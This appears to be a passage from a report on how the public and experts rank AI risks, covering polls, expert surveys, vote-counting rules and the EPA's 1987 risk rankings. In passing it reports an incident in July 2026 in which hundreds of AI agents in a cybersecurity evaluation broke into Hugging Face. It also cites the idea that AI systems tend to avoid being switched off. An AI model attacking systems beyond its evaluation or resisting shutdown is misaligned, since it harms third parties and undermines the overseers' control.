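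Loss of control rates as high as any other AI risk when people rate it alone, but it came second in two polls that asked people to choose between a pair of risks. In the Quinnipiac question about people and agents, it came behind misuse. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters leaned towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. These polls don't show whether economic disruption or misuse worries people more.

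The two pairs do not match perfectly. One poll covered voters and the other all adults, and "disruption in the economy" is broader than job loss. "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" could cover a terrorist with a pathogen, a government spying on its citizens or a chief executive laying off half his staff, so some of the 52% may have had job loss in mind. Ranking six risks properly by this method would take fifteen pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). Answering them all would be tedious, so a pollster would have to give each respondent a few pairs at random.

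Probabilities are the hardest to use because they can vary greatly with how the question is asked. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% that humans would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events with their odds, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

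The first group's answer of 5% is 750,000 times the second group's. In a world of eight billion people, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. Differences in what the two groups believed couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. A person who thinks extinction is a remote possibility may write 5% because she rarely uses numbers below 1%. Examples of freak accidents let her give a lower number, but they may also make her answer lower than the one she would have chosen without them. Since the answer format and the examples changed together, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. But it suggests that a poll figure such as "the public sees a 5% chance of extinction" mostly reflects how the question was asked.

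In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and which existential threat was most likely. The second question suits lay people better because it doesn't require numbers, and they rank risks more reliably than they quantify them.

### One population and three top risks

Suppose a pollster avoids all these problems and gets a complete, honest ordering of three risks from each of 100 people:

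- 45 people rank job loss first, misuse second and loss of control last.
- 30 people rank loss of control first, misuse second and job loss last.
- 25 people rank misuse first, loss of control second and job loss last.

She still has to choose a rule for combining the orderings. If she counts first choices, job loss wins with 45, followed by loss of control with 30 and misuse with 25.

She could instead hold a vote between each pair of risks. Misuse beats job loss by 55 to 45, because everyone outside the first group ranks it higher, and it beats loss of control by 70 to 30. Loss of control beats job loss by 55 to 45. So misuse moves from last place to first, and job loss falls from first to last.

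A third rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. Misuse gets 45 + 30 + (25 × 2) = 125 points. Job loss gets 45 × 2 = 90, and loss of control gets (30 × 2) + 25 = 85.

Loss of control can also win. Some elections drop the option with the fewest first choices and pass its votes to the next choice on each ballot. This method drops misuse first, its 25 votes go to loss of control, and loss of control beats job loss 55 to 45.

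| Counting rule | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | Job loss (45) | Loss of control (30) | Misuse (25) |
| Pairwise votes | Misuse (wins both) | Loss of control (wins one) | Job loss (wins none) |
| Points (2, 1, 0) | Misuse (125) | Job loss (90) | Loss of control (85) |
| Dropping the weakest | Loss of control (55) | Job loss (45) | Misuse (out first) |

Nobody in the example has changed her mind or answered carelessly. The points rule also requires the pollster to choose how much a first place is worth. If a first place earns *a* points and a second place still earns one, job loss scores 45*a* and misuse scores 75 + 25*a*, so job loss overtakes misuse once *a* is above 3.75. A pollster could defend such a value if she thinks people's top worries are much stronger than their second ones, but she can't tell from the orderings alone whether they are.

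Job loss does badly under the pairwise rule because 55 of the 100 people put it last. A poll that asked only for each person's greatest worry would not show this. The headlines "Job loss is the public's top AI worry" and "Most people rank job loss last" would both be true, and a minister who saw only the first would think she had a mandate. Misuse is the opposite case, since few people put it first and nobody puts it last.

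In practice, one risk might lead under every rule for combining people's rankings, in which case the choice of rule wouldn't matter. A pollster with each respondent's full ranking could check this quickly. The figures from AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and the other polls above aren't enough to check it, because they are only ratings, comparisons of single pairs, and totals.

### Whether worry about extinction displaces other worries

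Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick their hypotheses after seeing the data. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits.

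Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks but left their concern about immediate harms unchanged. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two. Throughout, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, which is consistent with the lean towards economic worries in the Foundation for American Innovation's poll.

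This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, since the sample was large and the assignment random. But a ranking can change even when no worry falls. Suppose a woman rates her worry about biased decisions at 7 out of 10 and extinction at 6. If a headline raises extinction to 8 and leaves bias at 7, she would now name extinction as her greatest concern in a poll, and the share of people naming bias would drop. The experiment also measured how people felt soon after reading a headline, so it doesn't show how a legislature would divide its limited time among AI risks.

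### How concern moved during 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An event like this could easily bring loss of control to mind, and it was real rather than from a film, so concern about that risk might well have jumped.

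The broadest measure barely changed after the break-in. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September, two months after the break-in, it was 53%.

Views on the pace of development look much the same. In a poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The two pollsters worded the question differently and drew on different panels, so the seven-point difference doesn't prove that concern fell, though it gives no evidence of a jump either. The gap between the parties may have widened. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Republicans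 may have followed President Trump, who had argued against slowing AI down, but the change of pollster could also explain part of the wider gap.

Confidence in AI hardly changed either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* put it at 46% in August, about the same as in late 2024, even though the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% over the same period. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

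Worry about jobs rose, and much of the increase clearly came before July. In February most Americans already told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and in March seven in ten said so in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worry grew most among young adults. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June about the next 20 years, 73% of people aged 18 to 29 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Among those over 65, the share rose from 58% to 63%. Gallup's national forecast shows a similar rise among under-30s, from 62% to 75% in one year.

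Gallup has also asked workers for years whether they worry "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". Gallup (2023) recorded 13% in 2017, with slightly different wording, then 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023. The figure fell to 20% in 2025 and rose to 27% in 2026. A break-in at a software platform is unlikely to make a truck driver or a bookkeeper fear replacement, so this increase probably has other causes.

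Unlike the other series, one from the Foundation for American Innovation shows that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over the last three years, to around four in ten. Expecting harm is different from feeling worried, as the older research on worry would suggest, and people may be getting used to a technology whose effects they increasingly dislike.

The break-in may still have affected public concern. The measures that stayed flat were about AI in general, whereas a story about agents escaping control should mainly raise concern about that specific risk. Quinnipiac's figures for human survival (73%) and autonomous agents (33%) would be expected to move, but it is impossible to tell whether they did from a single reading in September. YouGov's headline that month was that concerns were rising quickly.

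Even a clear jump in concern would have several possible causes. By September, data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns, industry figures had warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, and leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of those warnings may have been reactions to the break-in, in which case the break-in raised concern partly through what other people said about it. All Americans lived through these events at the same time, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

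In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked two samples the same core questions about AI. The first sample of 1,330 people answered between 17 February and 20 March, and the second of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third wave in the autumn would narrow the possibilities by showing how far opinion had moved since early summer, but it still could not separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings. Comparing people who had heard of the break-in with people who hadn't would not help much, because those who follow AI news probably already had different worries.

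Researchers could avoid this problem with random assignment, as in the headline experiments. They could give half of a sample an account of the break-in and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone to choose between loss of control and job loss. But many participants would already have heard about the attack, so the experiment would mostly measure the effect of being reminded of it.

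## How experts rank AI risks and where the public differs

Expert rankings of AI risks also come from surveys. Experts usually know more than the public about the risks, but survey designers still have to choose whom to ask, which risks to list and how to combine the answers. Because these choices differ, AI experts look deeply worried about catastrophe in some surveys and hardly mention it in others.

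### How 272 experts produced a ranking

For their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues took 24 risks from a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts answered anonymously, which makes it harder for people to follow the most famous person on the panel. They also read each other's reasons, which helps anyone who misunderstood a definition.

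The experts spread their percentage points over these five levels of harm, which each risk might cause by 2030:

- negligible: minor injuries at most, or losses under $10,000
- minor: worse injuries but no deaths, or losses up to $1 million
- substantial: 1 to 99 deaths, or losses up to $100 million
- severe: up to a million deaths, or losses up to $10 billion
- catastrophic: more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion

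The scale has similar descriptions for eight other areas, including privacy and democratic norms. The experts filled it in for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are, without new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

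| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

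"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. Loss of control falls partly under dangerous capabilities and partly under misalignment, a separate category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's.

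Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means little. The average also treats each step on the scale as equal, although each step up represents many times more deaths. A risk that was certain to kill 10,000 people would score 4, while a risk with a 70% chance of killing 50 people and a 30% chance of killing two million would score only 3.6 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5), although its expected deaths are about 600,000, sixty times as many. This affects the actual ranking, where false information took fifth place although misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%).

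Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks probably aren't independent. One disaster could count under several risks, and if the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. The panel did not estimate the combined chance.

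When the same experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, the resulting list differed from their ranking by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected from random picks. Overreliance came eighth on this list and twentieth by severity. An official who wanted to follow "the experts' priorities" would have to choose between the two lists, and neither shows where additional money should go.

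### What the probabilities depend on

Nearly everyone on the panel had worked on AI risk. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, contacted their professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than other experts. That doesn't make them wrong, since cardiologists probably worry more about heart disease than other doctors do, and people don't usually distrust their judgment for that reason.

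Risk ratings depend on the thresholds for each level of harm at least as much as on who gives them. In a pilot, "catastrophic" financial losses began at $10 billion. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which experts would have had to call catastrophic.

The scale also equates financial losses with deaths, but at different rates for different levels of harm. Harm becomes severe at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. It becomes catastrophic at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Relative to deaths, the financial threshold is therefore ten times lower for catastrophic harm than for severe harm. Experts who gave cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe may have been imagining very large financial losses over a year rather than a million deaths.

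Forecasting tournaments used a much stricter threshold, counting only events that killed 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. Participants gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing such an event by 2030. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about sixty times the top of that range. Both estimates could be reasonable, because most events that pass the panel's threshold would kill far fewer than 800 million people.

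But the groups differed as well as the thresholds. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Separating the two effects would require asking both groups about both thresholds. Until that happens, the experts' 21.5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a poor input for an expected-harm calculation.

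The order of the risks is somewhat safer to use, since all 24 were rated on the same scale. But the scale may favour sudden harms over gradual ones, because it is easier to picture a cyberattack causing a million deaths than to say when a slow decline in the quality of work becomes "catastrophic".

### Who counts as an expert

Defining "expert" differently gives a much less alarming picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology whose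 main dangers lie in how people use it.

The 3% probably understates worry about loss of control, because another 4% gave answers that the researchers filed under "alignment and control". The question also records only each person's first choice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. A researcher could easily give catastrophe more than a 10% chance and still name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day.

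O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a fair criticism of headlines that quote a single average.

People who know how to build AI don't always know the arguments about its dangers. Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, about ideas from both subjects. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Fifty-eight percent were as unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

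People who knew these ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but worried people could also be seeking out the research. The link is weak in any case. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23).

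Field also gave participants a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. The text was only a few pages long, but we might have expected a larger effect if people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments. The safety specialists in the sample differed sharply from everyone else, though there were at most about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

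For several of the six risks, neither kind of AI expert is an obvious authority. Someone who trains image-recognition models has no special knowledge of whether displaced bookkeepers find new work, and an AI safety specialist may not either. A labour economist would be a better guide to job loss, and a biologist to whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Saeri and colleagues therefore let participants choose the fields they felt competent to rate. Lack of transparency was chosen by 163 participants, inequality and unemployment by 66, and environmental harm by 34, with the other fields falling within that range. This is better than having everybody rate everything, but it relies on people's judgement of their own competence.

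### The same questions for experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Between August and October 2024, they asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned. Some figures may be off by a point because of rounding.

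| Concern about AI | Public | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating people | 78% | 65% | +13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% | +11 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | +6 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

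Job loss shows by far the largest gap between experts and the public, mostly because experts rated it so low. It ranked only sixth of the seven risks among the public. Reporting only the gap would therefore give the impression that job loss is the public's top concern, when impersonation and false information both worried more people. These results also supply some of the evidence on false information that the 2026 polls lacked, and they fit the idea that people worry about what they can easily recall. The list left out weapons, concentrated power and loss of control, so the results can't show where those would rank.

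The public was more pessimistic than the experts about harm in general. About "major harm to humans" from AI within 20 years, 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought it was extremely or very likely. Another 14% of the public and 4% of the experts weren't sure.

Among the public, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, compared with 39% of the experts. For truck drivers the pattern was reversed, and 62% of the experts but only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs. We would not expect this if the public simply exaggerated job losses. In 2024, 51% of the experts also said AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers do, compared with 19% of the public.

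Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, so the expert average would have been closer to the public's if the sample had included more women.

The UK public and researchers seem to agree about AI's main harms but disagree about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms from a survey of the UK public, and both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so the exact figures aren't comparable, though neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 35 points.

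A German study found something similar. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1,100 Germans mentioned earlier with 119 academics who work on AI. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, judging how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. With answers converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the academics on average rated risk 15 points lower than the public did and benefit 20 points higher.

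"Expert" is again a loose description, since 62 of the 119 academics called themselves well informed or said they had only basic knowledge. Brauner and colleagues also report that experts give risk less weight than the public does in their overall judgement of AI. This holds in comparisons between people, where perceived risk counted for about half as much among the academics, but in comparisons between statements it counted almost equally for both groups. The evidence that experts care less about risk is therefore mixed, though there is strong evidence that they expect more benefit.

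### Four kinds of disagreement

An expert and a member of the public can rank a risk differently for at least four reasons. They may disagree about how likely it is, how severe it would be, or what counts as a harm and so belongs in a calculation of expected harm. They may also disagree about whether to trust the people who supply the figures or promise to keep the risk down. Four of the statements in the German study help to separate these reasons.

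| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Good or bad overall (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / +18 | +44 / +57 | −51 / −46 |
| independently drives cars | +60 / +69 | −11 / +36 | +50 / +4 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 / +46 | +46 / +49 | +3 / −34 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | +71 / +55 | +62 / +46 | −51 / −22 |

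Experts and the public roughly agree on how bad losing control of AI would be, but they disagree about how likely it is. To confirm that a disagreement is about probability, a researcher could ask both groups how likely a precisely defined event is by a set date, then ask them to prioritize the risk assuming the same probability. If their priorities then matched, their different probability estimates would explain the original disagreement.

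Some of this gap may come from how people use a scale. The academics rated the likelihood that AI destroys humanity at −76, and the public rated it at −20. But when rating how good or bad that outcome would be, the public also gave a milder answer, −43 compared with −81 among the academics. Many of the public probably avoided the ends of the scale, since it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans would mind the end of humanity only half as much as academics. Avoiding the ends would also make their estimate of the likelihood look higher than it is.

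Most people in both groups expect self-driving cars, but they disagree about the severity of the risk. The public thinks the cars would be dangerous, and the academics, on balance, do not. To study this disagreement, a researcher would ask people to assume that the cars are on the road and then estimate the deaths and injuries. Comparing accident records from similar roads and weather could settle much of the argument. The dispute would then split into narrower ones, because one person may fear frequent small crashes and another may fear a software fault that stops every car in a city.

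The academics and the public differed on what counts as harm. The academics thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and both groups rated the personal risk about the same. But the academics rated the outcome as neutral, while the public rated it as clearly bad. Part of this disagreement is factual, because the academics also leaned towards expecting AI to create many jobs (+16), which the public doubted (−31). The academics may therefore have pictured people moving to new work.

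A researcher could remove factual disagreement by asking experts and the public to judge the same hypothetical case. Suppose AI replaces 10,000 bookkeepers, all of whom find other jobs within a year at the same pay, while accounting becomes cheaper for every small firm. An economist might call this a gain. One of the bookkeepers might call it a loss, because she was good at her trade and nobody needs it any more. If they both accept these facts and still differ, more labour statistics won't settle the disagreement.

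Experts also have difficulty deciding what counts as harm from AI. One participant in the Delphi study asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against what would have happened without AI. For example, a biased medical algorithm might delay kidney transplants for some patients who, without it, would need a test they can't afford. The delay harms these patients in absolute terms, but they may still be better off than they would have been without the algorithm.

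Disagreement between experts and the public may partly reflect how much each group trusts those in charge. The academics were more worried than the public about supervision in public places. How bad it would be depends heavily on who is watching and what they do with the recordings, but the survey didn't specify either. A researcher could test for distrust by describing the same system, with the same error rate, to everyone, and randomly telling each person that the police run it, a company runs it, or a court oversees it. If worry changes with who is in charge, then trust is part of the disagreement. The distrust might still be well founded, since some operators are more likely to abuse a system.

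Trust does not seem to explain much of the gap between experts and the public. In the American survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The larger difference was among the experts. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This fits Sjöberg's claim that experts are calmer about risks they help to manage. Company staff may also know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, so we can't tell from the gap alone which group is mistaken.

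### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

People often say the AI debate repeats the one over nuclear power, with calm experts and a frightened public. In 1979, experts ranked the risk of nuclear power much lower than lay groups did, and surveys of people who build or study AI show much the same pattern. In one American survey, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

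The experts in the 1979 study were specialists in assessing risk. Their closest counterparts in AI are the Delphi panel, who gave most of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, so it would be wrong to call them calm. Nobody has asked the public to use the same scale, so we can't say whether the panel is more or less worried than ordinary people. Anyone who says that "the experts" think the public is overreacting to AI probably means the developers and has left out the people who study its risks.

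The academics in the German study were more worried than the public about surveillance, AI favouring certain groups of people, and an elite influencing AI, and they thought all three more likely. The last of these is close to concentrated power, which ranked near the top of both of the Delphi panel's lists. So a government that followed experts instead of the public would probably worry less about jobs and more about who controls the technology.

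All of these expert surveys predate July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers who thought loss of control was unlikely may have changed their minds since, and nobody has yet repeated the comparisons between experts and the public.

The experts of 1979 also had records of how many people most of the hazards killed each year. AI researchers can begin to collect similar records for fraud and false information. There are no cases of large-scale loss of control to count, and the Delphi panel's estimates of severity diverged most over how likely a catastrophe is.

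## Why the largest risk is not always the first priority

Even a perfect ranking of AI risks by size would not determine which one to work on first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran into this problem in the 1980s, when it compared its staff's ranking of environmental risks with the public's and found that its own priorities were closer to the public's. That finding does not prove that public fear wastes money.

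### What the agency found in 1987

Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, had about 75 of its managers and experts compare the risks from 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, appeared in February 1987. Frederick Allen, who took part, summarised it later that year in *Environmental Risk*, an issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. The staff considered four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damage to materials. They ranked the problems roughly within each kind but didn't combine the four rankings, which would have meant deciding how much wetland destruction is as bad as one case of cancer.

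Allen compared these rankings with polls the Roper Organization conducted from 1984 to 1986. The two lists used different categories, so the table pairs the closest ones.

| Problem | Public's rank (of 15) | Staff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Medium to low |
| Oil tanker spills | 5 | Medium to low |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health |
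| Pesticides on food | 7 | High to medium overall |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare |

The two groups agreed on some problems, including outdoor air pollution, which both ranked fairly high. The widest gap was over chemical waste, which 76% of the public called a "most serious" problem. The staff accepted that some waste sites were very dangerous, but relatively few people lived near them. Nearly everyone breathes indoor air, yet the public ranked indoor air pollution tenth, perhaps because it is familiar, undramatic and seldom anyone's fault.

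Allen thought the public had ranked global warming last because its effects were far off and few people knew much about it. He expected concern to grow as people learned more, and it did. Thomas Miller and Edward Keller of Roper reported in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that the share of people calling the greenhouse effect "very serious" rose from 33% in 1988 to 48% in 1990, which brought public opinion closer to the experts' view. But the share who said the same of oil spills rose from 38% to 60% over those two years, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, even though experts still considered the risk fairly low.

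The EPA's priorities matched the public's because worried citizens complained to Congress, Congress passed laws against the hazards they complained about, and the agency spent its budget carrying out those laws.

### Why the mismatch doesn't prove misallocation

The staff ranked residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls already in place. Minard, in *A focus on risk*, gives the example of sewage. Nearly all American sewage passes through a treatment plant before it reaches a river, so the analyst counts only the harm from what the plants still discharge and from any sewage that goes untreated. A problem can therefore rank low because a lot of money is already spent controlling it.

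Suppose untreated sewage would make 10,000 people in a state ill each year, and treatment costing $100 million reduces that to 100. A ranking by residual risk counts only those 100 illnesses. If an official concluded that sewage was a minor problem and closed the treatment plants, the other 9,900 illnesses would return. But the illnesses that treatment already prevents don't justify spending more on it, because another $1 million might prevent only two of the remaining 100. Thomas told the magazine that the last 5% of pollution control is usually the most difficult and costly.

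*Unfinished Business* acknowledged that some problems might be small because of the agency's attention. A large budget for a low-ranked problem could mean that a programme is working well or that it is wasting money, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. Good control is probably only part of the reason hazardous waste ranked low, because Allen stressed how few people were exposed.

The public and the staff had also answered different questions. The staff estimated harm to the whole country and deliberately left out whether people had chosen a risk, could control it or were used to it. Roper's respondents could consider all of this. They don't seem to have badly misjudged their own exposure, since only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% called chemical waste a most serious problem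 without feeling threatened by it themselves. They may have been worried for other people, or about something besides health.

Neither group had said where additional money should be spent. Roper came closest to asking this when it asked whether there was enough regulation of industrial toxic waste, and 76% said there wasn't. But respondents could say so without accepting less regulation of anything else.

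Rankings also depend on how people group the problems. In 1996 James Hammitt asked people at a conference on risk, most of them professionals or students in the field, to sort 24 risks into high, medium and low importance. *Comparative Risk Analysis* reports that 64% of them put pollution of surface waters in the top group. The EPA's staff had split it into several kinds, such as farm runoff and industrial discharge, and had ranked none of them high. Hammitt suggests that the grouping may explain the difference, and he sees no principled way to choose one. The problem mostly goes away if officials compare actions instead, because a new filter at a factory prevents the same amount of harm however the risks are grouped.

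### What the 1990 review added

William Reilly, who ran the EPA after Thomas, asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists and other experts, to check the 1987 rankings. The first recommendation in the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), was that the EPA should direct its efforts to the greatest opportunities for reducing risk. These are not always the greatest risks, because a modest risk with a cheap remedy can offer a better opportunity than a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

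The board didn't keep to this distinction. Elsewhere in the report, it wanted money to go to the problems that posed the greatest risks, but added that budgets need not be exactly proportional to risk because some risks are cheap to reduce. Its practical work was closer to the first recommendation. A subcommittee drew up 60 possible measures for 13 problems and proposed judging such measures by how much risk each would remove, how likely it was to work, how much it would cost and how quickly it could start.

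The board had serious doubts about the data. Its health subcommittee questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately when so little was known about people's exposure to pollutants and their long-term effects. Most of the 31 problems were also so broad that the board saw no rigorous way to check their order. The staff had drawn up the list to match existing laws and programmes, so it left out the loss of natural habitat. The board considered that loss one of the most serious ecological risks.

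For these reasons the board produced no numbered ranking of its own. The ecology subcommittee sorted problems into three groups, with global warming in the highest and groundwater pollution in the lowest. The health subcommittee named four problems for which the evidence best supported a high ranking, including indoor air pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals. The board's review therefore supported several of the staff's more surprising judgements, but with less precision than a list from 1 to 31 would suggest.

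Better data would not have settled the order completely, because somebody still has to decide whether a risk to infants is worse than a risk to old people, or whether cancer is worse than infertility. The board wrote that "subjective values always will — and should — influence the ranking". It also thought that some widespread and long-lasting problems should count as high risks even when the data are incomplete, because waiting could do more damage than acting unnecessarily. On this view, money spent now on an irreversible harm may be worth more than the same money spent after the science is settled.

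### What happened to budgets and in the states

Henry Habicht, Reilly's deputy, wrote in 1991 that the EPA's offices had drawn up four-year plans around high-risk problems and that these plans had guided the agency's budget request for 1992. This is the agency's own account, and it describes plans and requests, which are easier to change than spending. Konisky (1999) concludes in *Comparative Risk Projects* that the 1987 report did not immediately shift the EPA's resources or change how the public saw the risks.

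The law was one obstacle. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes with different standards, and these left it little freedom to set priorities across all its problems.

Senator David Durenberger objected to the idea that environmental programmes compete for a fixed sum. Congress had paid for Superfund, the programme that cleans up abandoned waste sites, with a new tax on chemicals, so closing it would not have sent the money to indoor air pollution. He granted that programmes do compete to some extent within a single year's budget. His objection still leaves a case for comparing risks, but only when deciding how to use money and staff that somebody can move.

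The method spread widely, although federal spending changed little, if at all. By 1999 all ten EPA regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed such projects, and many of the later ones gave the public a larger role. In Vermont, an informal survey found that people worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. A public committee of 20 then spent a year studying the evidence with help from state employees. It ranked indoor air pollution as the greatest health risk and drinking water fifth.

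Minard reported in 1991 that Vermont's project had a small positive effect on the state's policies. Washington State did more, passing a broad clean air law after its project ranked air pollution high. Washington and Colorado also worked with the EPA to direct federal grants to their higher risks. Minard had some reason to emphasise successes because he had directed the Vermont project, and Washington might have passed its law anyway. Still, these cases suggest that a ranking has more effect when the people who make it can also reach the legislature.

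The 1987 report also had a use that its writers may not have intended. According to Louisiana State University's law school, people who wanted to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections later used the report to argue their case.

### The harm averted by the next dollar

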